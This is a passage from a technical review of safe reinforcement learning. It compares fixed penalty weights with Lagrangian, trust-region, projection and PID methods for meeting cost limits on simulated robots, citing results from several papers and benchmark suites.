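| Walker2d | 3,364; 24.6% | 3,199; 28.4% | 824; 13.6% | 266; 17.8% | 592; 25.2% |
| Hopper | 2,611; 31.5% | 1,768; 31.4% | 866; 15.7% | 329; 14.3% | 1,139; 26.0% |
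| Humanoid | 617; 28.6% | 617; 28.1% | 1,152; 28.5% | 119; 30.5% | 606; 24.3% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,990; 37.8% | 2,462; 40.8% | −0.4; 13.9% | −2.4; 13.9% | 1,547; 26.7% |
| Ant | 1,313; 36.7% | 1,234; 35.9% | 1,012; 16.6% | 957; 16.7% | 1,032; 15.2% |

Tessler and colleagues conclude that RCPO met or nearly met the constraint on every robot. They also conclude that it beat the fixed weights that met the constraint on every robot except Walker2d, though they say it is unclear which did better on Hopper.

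That reading is generous, because RCPO slightly exceeded the limit on three of the six robots. In Walker2d, the agent with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times RCPO's return, and the agent with a weight of 0.1 also beat RCPO. In Ant, RCPO beat the agent with a weight of 0.1 by about 2%. But a strict pass-or-fail rule would be unfair to RCPO in HalfCheetah, where it exceeded the limit by 1.7 percentage points and produced a robot that could run. Both fixed weights that met the limit there earned nothing.

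The results are also noisy. Hopper's and Swimmer's returns each fell by about a third when the penalty weight rose from 0 to 0.00001. A weight that small can't plausibly have caused the drops. Over 1,000 steps at 30% torque, it would subtract 0.003 points if the researchers recorded torque as a fraction, or 0.3 if they recorded it as a percentage. The drops are more likely to come from chance, and they are far larger than RCPO's 2% lead in Ant.

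The larger problem is that the weights were spaced far apart. In Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant, average torque was above the limit at a weight of 0.00001 and well below it at 0.1, so the weights most worth trying were in between, a range that spans a factor of 10,000. In Swimmer, torque crossed the limit between 0.1 and 100, a thousandfold gap. Humanoid was the only robot whose results didn't indicate which weights to try next, because torque was between 28% and 31% at all four weights.

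RCPO brought five of the robots to between 24% and 27% torque using the same starting multiplier and step-size schedule. No single fixed weight came close to doing that. This is a practical advantage for a designer with many robots and one torque limit, even if a separately tuned weight could match RCPO on each robot.

### Does a high return call for a heavy penalty?

Tessler and colleagues attribute their results to differences in the size of returns between tasks. They argue that the penalty weight has to be large to have any effect on a task with high returns, but that the same weight can ruin performance on a task with low returns. They compare two tasks, Ant and Swimmer. At a weight of 0.1, Ant kept about three-quarters of its unpenalised return and met the limit, while Swimmer lost more than four-fifths of its return and still failed to meet the limit.

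HalfCheetah doesn't fit this explanation. Its unpenalised return was more than twice the ant's, so a weight of 0.1 should have affected it less, but its return fell from 2,990 to −0.4.

The important quantity is how much return the robot gives up for each unit of torque it saves, and total return is a poor guide to that. The standard ant task gives a point for every step the robot stays upright, so an ant can earn about 1,000 points in 1,000 steps without going anywhere. All three low-torque ants, including RCPO's, had returns close to 1,000, so they may have been standing nearly still. The cheetah task has no such bonus for a robot that stops running.

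Even so, there is no reason to expect one weight to suit every task, because the best weight depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs between tasks. This is a reason to choose a weight for each task, but it doesn't show that RCPO would outperform a weight chosen that way.

Tessler and colleagues also give a reason why even a well-chosen fixed weight could fail. Returns are low at the start of training because the agent can't yet do the task, so a large penalty may dominate, and the agent learns to satisfy the constraint and gets stuck there. A multiplier that starts at zero avoids this early pressure. This could explain why the ant in Achiam and colleagues' experiment never earned a reward at a weight of 5. Neither paper tests the idea directly by training a new agent with the weight fixed from the start at the value RCPO converges to. If that agent failed, the problem would be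 the timing of the penalty and not its size.

### The cheetah again

*Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 post on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, describes a reproduction of the HalfCheetah experiment that used a different implementation of PPO and kept nearly all the original settings. The adaptive agent ran while staying within the torque limit, which supports Tessler and colleagues' main result on this robot.

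The useful fixed weights were quite different in the original experiment and the reproduction. In the original, the cheetah earned −0.4 at a weight of 0.1. In the reproduction, it earned about 1,500 at a weight of 1, although its average torque of 39% was still well above the original limit. At weights of 10 and 100, it applied no torque and did not move. Once again, the limit fell between the torques produced by two of the tested weights, this time 1 and 10.

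The post suggests that PPO's clipping weakened the penalty by keeping each policy update small, but this can't be the whole explanation because Tessler and colleagues also used PPO. A simpler possible explanation is a difference in units. If they recorded torque as a percentage and the reproduction used a fraction, a weight of 0.1 in the original would be equivalent to 10 in the reproduction, and the cheetah stood still at both of these weights. Different reward scaling in the two implementations could have a similar effect.

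The adaptive method also needed retuning. The multiplier's step size had to be larger than in the original, and it ended up above the policy's learning rate. This breaks the condition in Tessler and colleagues' convergence proof that the multiplier should change most slowly, but the agent still learned.

The published code may also contain an error. The line that updates the multiplier should subtract the torque limit from the measured torque, according to the comment above it, but it subtracts a variable named after the multiplier. The variable may hold the limit despite its name. If it does hold the multiplier, the update ignores the limit and moves the multiplier towards the average torque, and the adaptive agent's success would be partly luck.

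The post also has a small demonstration in which a cart balances a pole while staying in the left part of its track. The cart kept the pole balanced with weights of 10 and 100, the same weights that stopped the cheetah, but not with a weight of a million.

### Eight weights and an evolving population

Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, tested eight fixed penalty weights, from 0.00001 to 100 in tenfold steps, on Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Swimmer. They set the torque limit at 40% and used five independent test runs for each evaluation during training.

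No weight worked well on all five robots. Weights up to 0.1 usually gave high returns and too much torque, while weights of 1 or more usually reduced both. The smallest two weights earned about 4,000 in Ant and 7,500 in HalfCheetah, and a weight of 0.1 earned about 200 in Swimmer. The study therefore confirms, on a finer grid, that good weights differ between tasks. (Tenfold steps can still miss a narrow range, and a 2026 study tried 25 weights.)

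However, unlike with an ordinary penalised agent, Hu and colleagues applied the fixed penalty to only part of the training. They used evolutionary reinforcement learning, which keeps a population of policies and breeds new ones from those with the highest reward. A separate learner trains on the experience that the population gathers, and a copy of it regularly joins the population. Only this learner was penalised, so evolution still favoured policies with high reward, whatever their torque.

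The effect was clearest at weights of 1, 10 and 100. In HalfCheetah, torque fell quickly at first, then rose again between 100,000 and 500,000 training steps as the reward grew. Hu and colleagues think this happened because the population filled the learner's memory with experience from policies that ignored torque. If they are right, the heavy penalties failed because half of the algorithm counteracted them. An ordinary agent with the same weights might have done better, but the study doesn't include one.

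Hu and colleagues' own method, evolutionary constrained reinforcement learning (ECRL), considers torque when selecting policies and gives each member of the population its own multiplier. For the final comparison, they used one fixed penalty weight, 0.001, on every robot, even though they had just found that no single weight suits every task.

This fixed penalty was a very weak baseline. Torque can't exceed 1 on the paper's scale, so over 1,000 steps a weight of 0.001 can subtract at most one point from the return, and the ant was earning thousands. This agent would be hard to distinguish from one with no penalty.

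In Ant, all the methods met the limit, and the fixed penalty performed about as well as ECRL. Only ECRL met the limit in Hopper and Swimmer. None met it in HalfCheetah or Walker2d, although ECRL came closest. RCPO also failed on those four robots, so changing the multiplier during training was not enough to meet the limit.

ECRL may also have benefited from heavier penalties. The multipliers in its population started at random values between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5, which is 500 times the fixed weight of 0.001. They could change by at most 0.000006 per update, so most probably stayed near their starting values. Hu and colleagues also tested ECRL's selection rule with a fixed weight, and this version did worse than ECRL on most of the robots, but the weight was again 0.001. A fixed weight of around 0.5 would have made the test fairer.

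### The early comparisons side by side

The last column gives the results as measured against each study's own cost limit.

| Study | Fixed weights tried | Tuned for each task? | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achiam and colleagues, Ant-Circle | 1, 5, 50 | No | CPO |
| Tessler and colleagues, six robots | 0, 0.00001, 0.1, 100 | No | RCPO in Swimmer and Humanoid; weight 0 in Walker2d; near tie in Ant; Hopper and HalfCheetah depend on whether a small excess is acceptable |
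| Yang and colleagues, two point-mass tasks | One, value not given | Not stated | PCPO; the fixed penalty earned slightly more than PDO |
| ICLR Blogposts, HalfCheetah | 0, 0.00001, 1, 10, 100 | No finer search reported | RCPO |
| Hu and colleagues, five robots | Eight, from 0.00001 to 100 | No; 0.001 for every robot in the final comparison | ECRL in Hopper and Swimmer; near tie in Ant; no feasible method in HalfCheetah or Walker2d |

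## What do the benchmark suites show, and do they include a fixed-penalty baseline?

The five benchmark suites below compare Lagrangian, trust-region and projection methods with one another, but none lists an agent trained on reward minus a fixed penalty, so they can't show whether any of these methods beats such an agent. For the methods they include, the suites should give a better test than the early comparisons, which mostly came from researchers who were introducing a new algorithm and had picked the tasks themselves. Suites run many algorithms on the same tasks, and their builders usually have no algorithm of their own to promote.

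### Eighteen tasks and five algorithms

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym's 18 constrained tasks from three robots, three jobs and two densities of obstacles. Point has one motor for driving and one for turning, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. The jobs are reaching goals, pressing whichever button is lit, and pushing a box to a target. The obstacles include hazards, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Any step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost, whatever the robot touched.

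"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and the Doggo robot for 100 million, with three seeds per task and a cost limit of 25 in every experiment. The paper tuned each class of algorithm by hand to reach reasonable performance, and it cautions that the results don't show the best each class can do.

The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, relative to PPO. Excess cost is how far cost exceeds the limit at the end of training, and the last column is the average cost per step throughout training.

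| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

On a task where PPO's cost was 125, an excess of 0.026 would mean a cost of about 28, and CPO's 0.593 would mean about 84. The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost two-thirds or more of the return. CPO kept most of the return but removed only about half of TRPO's excess cost. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, so by their rule CPO did clearly worse than the Lagrangian methods.

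The PPO and TRPO baselines are unconstrained, and the paper reports no run with a fixed penalty weight above zero. The benchmark shows that an agent trained to avoid hazards hits fewer of them than one trained only on the task reward, but a fixed penalty of 0.1 might have had the same effect.

The results behind these averages also differ greatly between robots. TRPO-Lagrangian kept 57% of PPO's return with Point but 5% with Doggo, and PPO-Lagrangian kept none with Doggo. Doggo can learn to walk without the constraint, so the constraint stopped it from learning the task.

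### The argument against a fixed trade-off

Ray and colleagues argue against fixed penalties without testing one. They object that nobody can check a penalty weight before training and that the weight doesn't ensure safety during training, citing three earlier papers, including the CPO paper, for these objections. They conclude that constraints solve both problems.

Their own results support this only in part. A cost limit states the requirement directly, unlike a penalty weight. But a designer still has to train the agent to find out whether the algorithm meets the limit. CPO, given a limit of 25, exceeded it on virtually every task. Doggo also earned nothing under PPO-Lagrangian's adaptive penalty, the same failure they warn a severe fixed penalty can cause.

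The second argument has a similar weakness. The Lagrangian methods cut cost during training to about a quarter of PPO's. However, Ray and colleagues point out that standard algorithms that don't store past experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. This applies equally to constrained and penalised algorithms. A fixed penalty also has its full weight from the first batch, while a multiplier that starts low has to build up. The Safety Gym results don't show which causes less damage during training.

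The paper's third point seems stronger. Safety requirements usually have a level beyond which more safety has no practical use. A cost limit can represent that level, but a fixed penalty keeps rewarding the agent for cutting cost below it, even if the designer would rather have the extra return.

### Why did CPO lose?

In the paper that introduced CPO, the algorithm followed its cost limits closely and outperformed PDO, a Lagrangian method. The Safety Gym experiments reversed this result, and Ray and colleagues say plainly that the two papers contradict each other. Joshua Achiam co-wrote both, so a rival team's careless implementation can't explain the reversal. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) writes that Safety Gym exposed the limits of CPO and prompted a shift to PID Lagrangian methods.

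Ray and colleagues argue that CPO failed to enforce the limit because its approximations were too inaccurate for these tasks, which they infer are harder than the ones in the CPO paper. Lagrangian methods also rely on approximations, but they did enforce the limit.

The earlier speed-and-steering example suggests how this could happen. Suppose CPO estimates that steering has no effect on cost, when in fact each extra unit adds 5. At the limit of 25, CPO leaves speed alone and raises steering by 1, which raises cost to 30. It then cuts speed by enough to bring the predicted cost back to 25, but the extra steering adds back most of what the cut removes, and cost settles at about 29.5. A Lagrangian method could make the same mistake about steering, but its multiplier would keep rising while measured cost was over 25, which would eventually force cost down. Ray and colleagues don't say which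 approximation was at fault, so this is only one possibility.

Two other differences between the papers may have contributed. Safety Gym's version of CPO leaves out the learned predictor of danger that gave CPO a safety margin in most of the original experiments. This omission can't fully explain the different results, because CPO also stayed within its limit in Point-Gather, where it had no predictor. The original paper also tried only two step sizes for PDO's multiplier, so PDO may have been poorly tuned in that comparison.

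### What happens when every algorithm gets a grid search?

Safety Gym's settings were tuned by hand, so CPO may have lost because its settings were bad. Gronauer (2022) partly addresses this in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, a suite of 16 tasks that combines four robots (a ball, a car, a drone and an ant) with four kinds of task (Circle, Gather, reaching goals among obstacles, and running between two boundaries without speeding). For each algorithm on each task, Gronauer searched a grid of settings with four seeds and kept the setting with the best return within the limit, or the one with the smallest violation if none met the limit.

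The averages below follow from his results. Return is relative to TRPO, which ignored cost.

| Algorithm | Average return | Tasks within the limit, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.48 | 13 |
| PDO | 0.43 | 12 |
| CPO | 0.35 | 13 |
| PCPO | 0.34 | 14 |

TRPO-Lagrangian ranked first among the constrained methods on 10 of the 16 tasks, so the Lagrangian advantage remained after the tuning. On Safety Gym, CPO had high returns but exceeded the limit. Here it met the limit as often as TRPO-Lagrangian did but had lower returns. The projection method, PCPO, met the limit most often but had the lowest average return, with almost no return on three of the tasks.

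Methods labelled "Lagrangian" also differ considerably in how well they meet the cost limit. On three of the four running tasks, PDO's cost was between 3.6 and 5.7 times the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit on two of those tasks and exceeded it by 60% on the third. Both methods adjust a multiplier in response to cost, though Gronauer used different optimisers for the two multipliers.

The scores appear to come from the same runs that he used to choose the settings, which would make every algorithm look somewhat better than it is. More importantly, no configuration met the cost limits consistently across all tasks, so every task needed tuning. Critics complain that penalty weights also need tuning for each task. He could have put penalised TRPO through the same grid search, with λ as one of its settings, which would have been close to the experiment needed to resolve this dispute.

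### When the limit is zero

For a self-driving car, an allowance of 25 collisions makes little sense. Two suites therefore aim for no unsafe events at all.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, built seven constrained algorithms on top of TRPO, kept plain TRPO as the unconstrained baseline and set the target cost to zero. They ran 45 tasks with two seeds each and tuned the method-specific settings by hand. None of the methods reliably reached zero cost. They ranked Lagrangian methods safest overall, followed by CPO and PCPO, then methods that correct each action just before the robot takes it. Results in the last group varied widely; for example, the Safety Layer cut a robot arm's cost from 23.9 to 0.5, but its cost with a walking robot was higher than plain TRPO's.

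The table shows results for four of the tasks, in which a robot moves to goals among eight hazards. Each cell gives the return, then the cost.

| Robot | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 26.2; 7.5 | 25.5; 2.5 | 25.9; 3.2 | 24.9; 3.7 |
| Swimmer | 31.5; 11.4 | 19.6; 4.3 | 26.6; 9.2 | 24.4; 9.3 |
| Walker | 56.7; 9.8 | 33.8; 3.4 | 51.9; 8.0 | 55.0; 10.0 |
| Three-joint arm | 19.9; 23.9 | 6.1; 2.1 | 16.3; 22.1 | 21.5; 16.3 |

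Point is the easy case, where all three constrained methods cut cost by half or more and lost very little return. With the other robots, the pattern is the one from Safety Gym. The Lagrangian method is much safer and earns much less, while CPO and PCPO stay close to TRPO on both counts. (PCPO's return with the arm is higher than TRPO's. With two seeds, that could easily be luck.)

When the cost limit is zero, a Lagrangian method's multiplier can never decrease, because cost can't be negative. With GUARD's step size of 0.005 and a steady cost of 5 per episode, the multiplier would rise by about 5 over 200 updates. The method then amounts to a penalty whose weight grows until training stops. The theorem that a good penalty weight exists also doesn't apply, since it requires some policy to have a cost strictly below the limit.

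None of these agents met the limit, so the results are points on a plot of return against cost. Judging CPO's point better than TRPO-Lagrangian's requires deciding how much return a unit of cost is worth, which is the same as choosing a penalty weight. A sweep of fixed weights would have drawn a curve on the same plot and shown which methods were above it. This would have been an unusually natural baseline for GUARD, but Zhao and colleagues didn't include it.

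Zhang and colleagues introduced Exact Penalty Optimization in SafeRL-Kit, a driving toolkit. They test on a toy task with a speed limit and on the driving simulator MetaDrive with twice the usual traffic density. They set the method's constant coefficient to 5 and its limit on predicted cost to 0.1, and call this simple technique surprisingly effective and robust.

The Lagrangian method in the same toolkit started its multiplier at zero, with a step size of 0.00001. If predicted cost stayed 10 over the limit, the paper's update rule would need about 50,000 updates to raise the multiplier to 5, the weight Exact Penalty Optimization had from the beginning. This slow start could account for some of the new method's advantage. Zhang and colleagues kept the step size small so that the multiplier would change more slowly than the policy.

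### Twenty algorithms on fourteen tasks

OmniSafe publishes the broadest comparison, which covers its own implementations of 20 algorithms, four of which ignore cost. The tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, which shares many tasks with Safety Gym. The cost limit is again 25, and each agent trains for 10 million steps. Six of the 14 tasks reward a robot for running and penalise it for going too fast. The other eight are navigation tasks in which Point and Car drive to goals or press buttons.

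The first two numeric columns below show the published results averaged over the eight navigation tasks. The last two show the number of tasks on which average cost was within the limit.

| Algorithm | Return, navigation | Cost, navigation | Navigation tasks within limit, of 8 | Running tasks within limit, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, ignoring cost | 27.9 | 182 | 0 | 0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8.0 | 29 | 2 | 5 |
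| PPO-Lagrangian | 4.6 | 33 | 3 | 5 |
| RCPO | 5.7 | 33 | 2 | 6 |
| TRPO with PID multiplier | 6.5 | 24 | 4 | 6 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 2.2 | 30 | 2 | 6 |
| CPO | 7.8 | 40 | 0 | 6 |
| PCPO | 5.9 | 43 | 1 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | 5.5 | 34 | 1 | 5 |
| CUP | 4.1 | 79 | 1 | 6 |
| P3O | −0.1 | 50 | 0 | 4 |
| TRPO with early termination | 10.2 | 24 | 8 | 6 |

CPO met the limit on all six running tasks and on none of the navigation tasks. This fits Ray and colleagues' guess that CPO did well in the paper that introduced it because the tasks were easier. On the navigation tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian had about the same return as CPO and a lower cost. PCPO had a lower return than CPO on every running task and a slightly higher cost on the navigation tasks, so its projection step doesn't seem to have helped.

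The counts are less reliable than they look because some failures were narrow. TRPO-Lagrangian failed one task with an average cost of 25.1, and PPO-Lagrangian failed another at 25.8, with a standard deviation of 35. In navigation, two easy tasks, one for each robot, account for about 70% of TRPO-Lagrangian's total return, so the averages mostly reflect those two tasks.

The same algorithm can also behave differently from one suite to another. In OmniSafe's four Car tasks, CPO averaged 23% of PPO's return and 18% of its excess cost. In Safety Gym's six Car tasks, the figures were 79% and 36%. Safety Gym's average includes two box-pushing tasks, and the simulators aren't identical, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. The implementation probably matters too. If so, whether CPO beats a penalty depends partly on the code used.

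P3O, which uses a constant coefficient, did badly on the navigation tasks, where it earned no reward on average and exceeded the cost limit on all eight. On one of them, its average cost was 66 with a standard deviation of 196, so most episodes probably had low costs while a few had costs in the hundreds. It did better on the running tasks, though it earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on five of the six. These results are weak evidence against constant coefficients in general, because the OmniSafe benchmark used default settings and a different coefficient might have done better. They also provide little evidence about an ordinary fixed penalty, which, unlike P3O's, keeps discouraging cost when the agent is under the limit.

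The best navigation results came from early termination, which stops an episode once its cost reaches the limit. On several tasks the average cost is exactly 25 with no variation, because every episode was cut off at the limit. A robot in use would need the same cut-off, so this falls somewhat short of learning to drive safely for 1,000 steps. Still, TRPO with this rule got more reward on average than every Lagrangian, trust-region and projection method, and the rule has no weight or multiplier to adjust.

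### How good would a fixed penalty have to be?

On the harder tasks, it might not have to be very good. Take Car's two button tasks. TRPO earned more than 20 on each of them by ignoring the obstacles. Every Lagrangian, trust-region and projection method in the table earned between −3 and 1.5. A robot that never moved would earn about zero, so a fixed penalty heavy enough to paralyse the robot would have been competitive on return. (It might still incur some cost, because gremlins can run into it.)

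The harder goal task for Car illustrates the same point, this time using the weighted coin described earlier. TRPO had a return of 32.2 and a cost of 191. Suppose the designer runs the TRPO agent in a random 13% of episodes and leaves the robot parked in the rest. If a parked robot has zero return and zero cost, the average return is 4.2 and the average cost is 25. TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 3.7 and a cost of 40, and CPO had a return of 3.6 and a cost of 33. Nobody would want a robot like this, but it beats both methods on the benchmark's own measures, and its only trained policy had a penalty weight of zero.

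The coin doesn't do better on every task. On the easier goal task for Car, it would earn 16.5 at a cost of 25, while TRPO-Lagrangian earned 27.0 at a cost of 26.8. A fixed penalty would have had to be well chosen to match TRPO-Lagrangian's result.

### Which baselines do the suites include?

| Suite | Ignoring cost | Using cost | Cost limit | Tuned fixed penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | PPO, TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO | 25 | No |
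| Bullet-Safety-Gym | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian, PDO, CPO, PCPO | Differs by task | No |
| SafeRL-Kit | None listed | CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, off-policy Lagrangian, Feasible Actor-Critic, Safety Layer, Recovery RL, Exact Penalty Optimization | 0.1 for most of its own implementations | No; Exact Penalty Optimization penalises only cost above the limit |
| GUARD | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian, Feasible Actor-Critic, an interior-point method (IPO), CPO, PCPO, Safety Layer, Unrolling Safety Layer | 0 | No |
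| Safety-Gymnasium, with OmniSafe's algorithms | Policy gradient, natural policy gradient, PPO, TRPO | The eleven in the table above, PPO with early termination, and PPO and TRPO versions of Sauté and Simmer, which add a safety budget to what the agent observes | 25 | No; P3O penalises only predicted cost above the limit |

CRAX, the 2026 suite by Tomilin and colleagues, includes a fixed-penalty baseline, PPOCost. To test fixed penalties properly, researchers would have to train PPOCost at many weights on each task.

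## How does a full sweep of fixed weights compare with automatic updates?

Most of the studies described so far tried only a few penalty weights, often a factor of ten or more apart, so the useful weights may lie between the ones tested. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) trained agents at 25 weights on every task, with ten seeds per weight. A March 2026 revision, retitled *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, increased the number of tasks from four to eight and compared the methods at two cost limits on each.

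### Twenty-five weights on eight tasks

All eight tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium. In four of them, the Point robot circles an area, drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the other four, the Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant robots run with a speed limit.

The weights in the revised study run from 0.1 to 10, each about 1.21 times the one before. Hu and colleagues used a much coarser grid, with each weight ten times the one before. Each agent trained for 35 million steps, and its result is its average return and cost over the last 5% of training. The sweep took 250 runs per task, or 2,000 in all.

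Another 480 runs compared three ways of setting the weight: a fixed weight chosen from the sweep, the ordinary Lagrangian rule (which Spoor and colleagues call the gradient update), and a PID-controlled multiplier. All three used PPO, with ten seeds each at each cost limit. One limit was 25 on every task, and the other was 10 on the navigation tasks and 400 on the running tasks. The whole study used about 57,000 processor-core hours.

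### From weights to a frontier

Each weight produces one average return and one average cost. Spoor and colleagues plotted return against cost and smoothed the points into a curve, which they call an empirical frontier. The slope of the curve shows how much return the agent gains when the designer allows one more unit of cost.

This shows PPO's average results at these 25 weights, including any runs that went badly, so it isn't quite the return–cost frontier defined earlier. Another training method could end up above PPO's results, and in October 2025 the team reported that the gradient update had done so on two tasks.

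The curves differ a good deal in shape. On the circle task, return rises steeply until cost reaches about 20, then levels off. Lowering the cost limit from 150 to 30 therefore reduces return only a little, but lowering it from 20 to 5 reduces it a lot. On the button task, the slope is fairly even, so each unit of cost allowed adds about the same return wherever the limit is.

Hopper's curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. A straight line from the end of the first steep part to the top of the second would pass above the flatter part, as the line from C to A passed above policy B in the earlier example. If the curve were the true frontier, an ordinary penalty would tend to select a policy at one end of the flatter part or the other, and never one in the middle. Some of the sweep's results in the middle may therefore be averages of slow and fast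 runs. The shape could also be partly an artefact, since results varied widely between seeds and the team thinks smoothing may explain a small dip in Hopper's return.

A steep curve means that obeying the limit greatly reduces the return, not that the task is hard to learn. The running tasks have steeper curves than the navigation tasks partly because their returns are in the thousands, while the navigation returns are in the tens.

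In the sweep's plots, return and cost generally fell as the weight rose, although return went up slightly over small stretches on the push task and Hopper. The weight at which cost crossed 25 differed from task to task, which agrees with earlier findings by Tessler and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues. Spoor and colleagues took this weight as the optimal one for a limit of 25, did the same for the second limit, and used the two weights in the final comparison.

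### Who won?

The winner was the method with the highest average return among those whose average cost was within the limit.

| Method | Navigation settings won, of 8 | Running settings won, of 8 | Total, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient update | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| PID | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| No method within the limit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The setting without a winner is the goal task at a limit of 25.

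The count favours automatic updates, but not overwhelmingly. They had two entries in the comparison, while the fixed weight had one. If all three methods were equally likely to win each of the 15 decided settings, a method chosen in advance would win two or fewer about 8% of the time. Even this calculation assumes that the settings are independent, although each task supplies two of them.

The running-task results show how the wins came about. Each cell gives the return, then the cost, with standard deviations over the ten seeds.

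| Task and limit | Fixed weight | Gradient update | PID | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292 ± 604; 6.3 ± 6.3 | 1,683 ± 38; 24.5 ± 6.2 | 1,444 ± 510; 26.6 ± 15.7 | Gradient |
| Walker2d, 25 | 2,669 ± 61; 3.0 ± 3.8 | 3,128 ± 77; 22.6 ± 5.6 | 3,132 ± 82; 29.8 ± 12.7 | Gradient |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | 2,862 ± 67; 4.8 ± 3.0 | 2,746 ± 541; 22.3 ± 15.1 | 2,965 ± 87; 16.8 ± 28.3 | PID |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602 ± 6,697; 0.5 ± 1.0 | 3,387 ± 23; 27.8 ± 5.0 | 3,332 ± 73; 18.6 ± 7.6 | PID |
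| Hopper, 400 | 1,980 ± 623; 429 ± 199 | 1,683 ± 141; 358 ± 35 | 1,713 ± 160; 347 ± 45 | PID |
| Walker2d, 400 | 4,334 ± 1,189; 410 ± 319 | 3,400 ± 418; 382 ± 59 | 4,089 ± 611; 418 ± 25 | Gradient |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089 ± 1,972; 284 ± 428 | 2,940 ± 534; 315 ± 191 | 3,366 ± 818; 387 ± 62 | Fixed |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023 ± 982; 506 ± 296 | 2,727 ± 1,055; 323 ± 163 | 2,204 ± 4,392; 377 ± 132 | Gradient |

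At a cost limit of 25, the fixed weight was too heavy on all four robots, and its average cost was never above 6.3. At a limit of 400, it had the highest return on all four, but its cost exceeded the limit on three.

Some of the wins are also very narrow. On Walker2d with a cost limit of 25, the gradient update and PID had nearly identical returns, and the gradient update won because PID exceeded the limit by 4.8. On Hopper, PID exceeded the limit by 1.6 with a standard deviation of 15.7, so another set of ten seeds could easily have put it under. A method that targets a cost of 25 will often finish slightly above it.

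### The circle task: a weight that was too heavy

On the circle task with a cost limit of 25, the fixed weight produced an average cost of 4.75, with a standard deviation of 3.93. Among ten runs, none can be more than three standard deviations above the mean, so all ten agents had costs below 17. They were all safe but more cautious than they needed to be.

The agents also gave up a lot of return by keeping their cost near 5 when the limit was 25, because the curve for this task is steepest below a cost of 20. Spoor and colleagues note that the result was still close to their empirical frontier. The agents therefore did about as well as other agents with a cost near 5, but they were compared with agents that were allowed a cost of 25.

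Smoothing could explain how a weight chosen to give a cost of 25 can give less than 5. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five neighbouring weights have costs of 120, 60, 5, 4 and 3, and that the smoothed curve replaces each cost with the average of itself and its two neighbours. The middle weight's cost then appears to be 23. A designer reading the curve would expect this weight to come just under a limit of 25, but its actual cost would be 5.

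A designer who saw that result would lower the weight and train again, or check the next lower weight in the sweep. The study did neither, so it tested only one way of choosing a weight from a sweep, and the weight chosen that way worked badly on this task.

### HalfCheetah: a safe loser and an unsafe winner

HalfCheetah gave the fixed weight its only win on the running tasks, and it's the less convincing of the two HalfCheetah results.

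At a limit of 25, PID had the highest return, 2,965, about 100 more than the fixed weight's. The fixed weight had a higher return and a lower cost than the gradient update. Its standard deviations were also small, and by the same reasoning as before, all ten of its runs had costs below 14, under the limit. PID's average cost was 16.8, but its standard deviation of 28.3 is possible only if at least one run averaged more than 50, twice the limit.

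At a limit of 400, the fixed weight instead had the highest return and the lowest average cost of the three methods. But the standard deviation of its cost was 428, and costs can't be negative, so at least one run must have averaged more than 800. The return varied nearly as much. Most likely, a few cheetahs ran very fast and exceeded the speed limit while the rest stayed slow, and the average of the two groups happened to be below 400.

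This resembles the earlier coin toss between a reckless policy and a timid one, except that the outcome was settled at random only once, during training. A designer who trains one cheetah at this weight gets either a slow one or a fast one.

Spoor and colleagues point out that a method can do well on average and still produce individual runs that break the limit. They ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

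### Ant: worse than standing still

The worst result for a fixed weight was an average return of −2,602, on Ant with a limit of 25. An overly heavy penalty alone doesn't explain this, because, as in the torque experiments, an ant should be able to collect about 1,000 points by standing still, which keeps it within the speed limit.

The standard deviation of 6,697 suggests one or more runs failed badly. If none of the ten ants earned more than 3,387, the gradient update's average, at least one must have earned less than −9,000. The median of the ten runs would help here, because one very low score can pull the average below zero even if most of the ants walked well.

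PID's mean return on Ant at a limit of 400 was 2,204 with a standard deviation of 4,392, which suggests that at least one PID run collapsed too. The fixed-weight collapse on Ant suggests that training at this weight can fail, but ten runs are too few to estimate how often.

The two automatic methods also did worse on Ant when the limit was looser. When the limit rose from 25 to 400, the gradient update's reward fell from 3,387 to 2,727, and PID's fell from 3,332 to 2,204. An ant trained for a limit of 25 is well within a limit of 400, so a designer whose limit was 400 would have gotten more reward by setting it to 25 for either algorithm. On Hopper, the gradient update's reward was 1,683 at both limits, although its cost was almost 15 times higher at the looser one.

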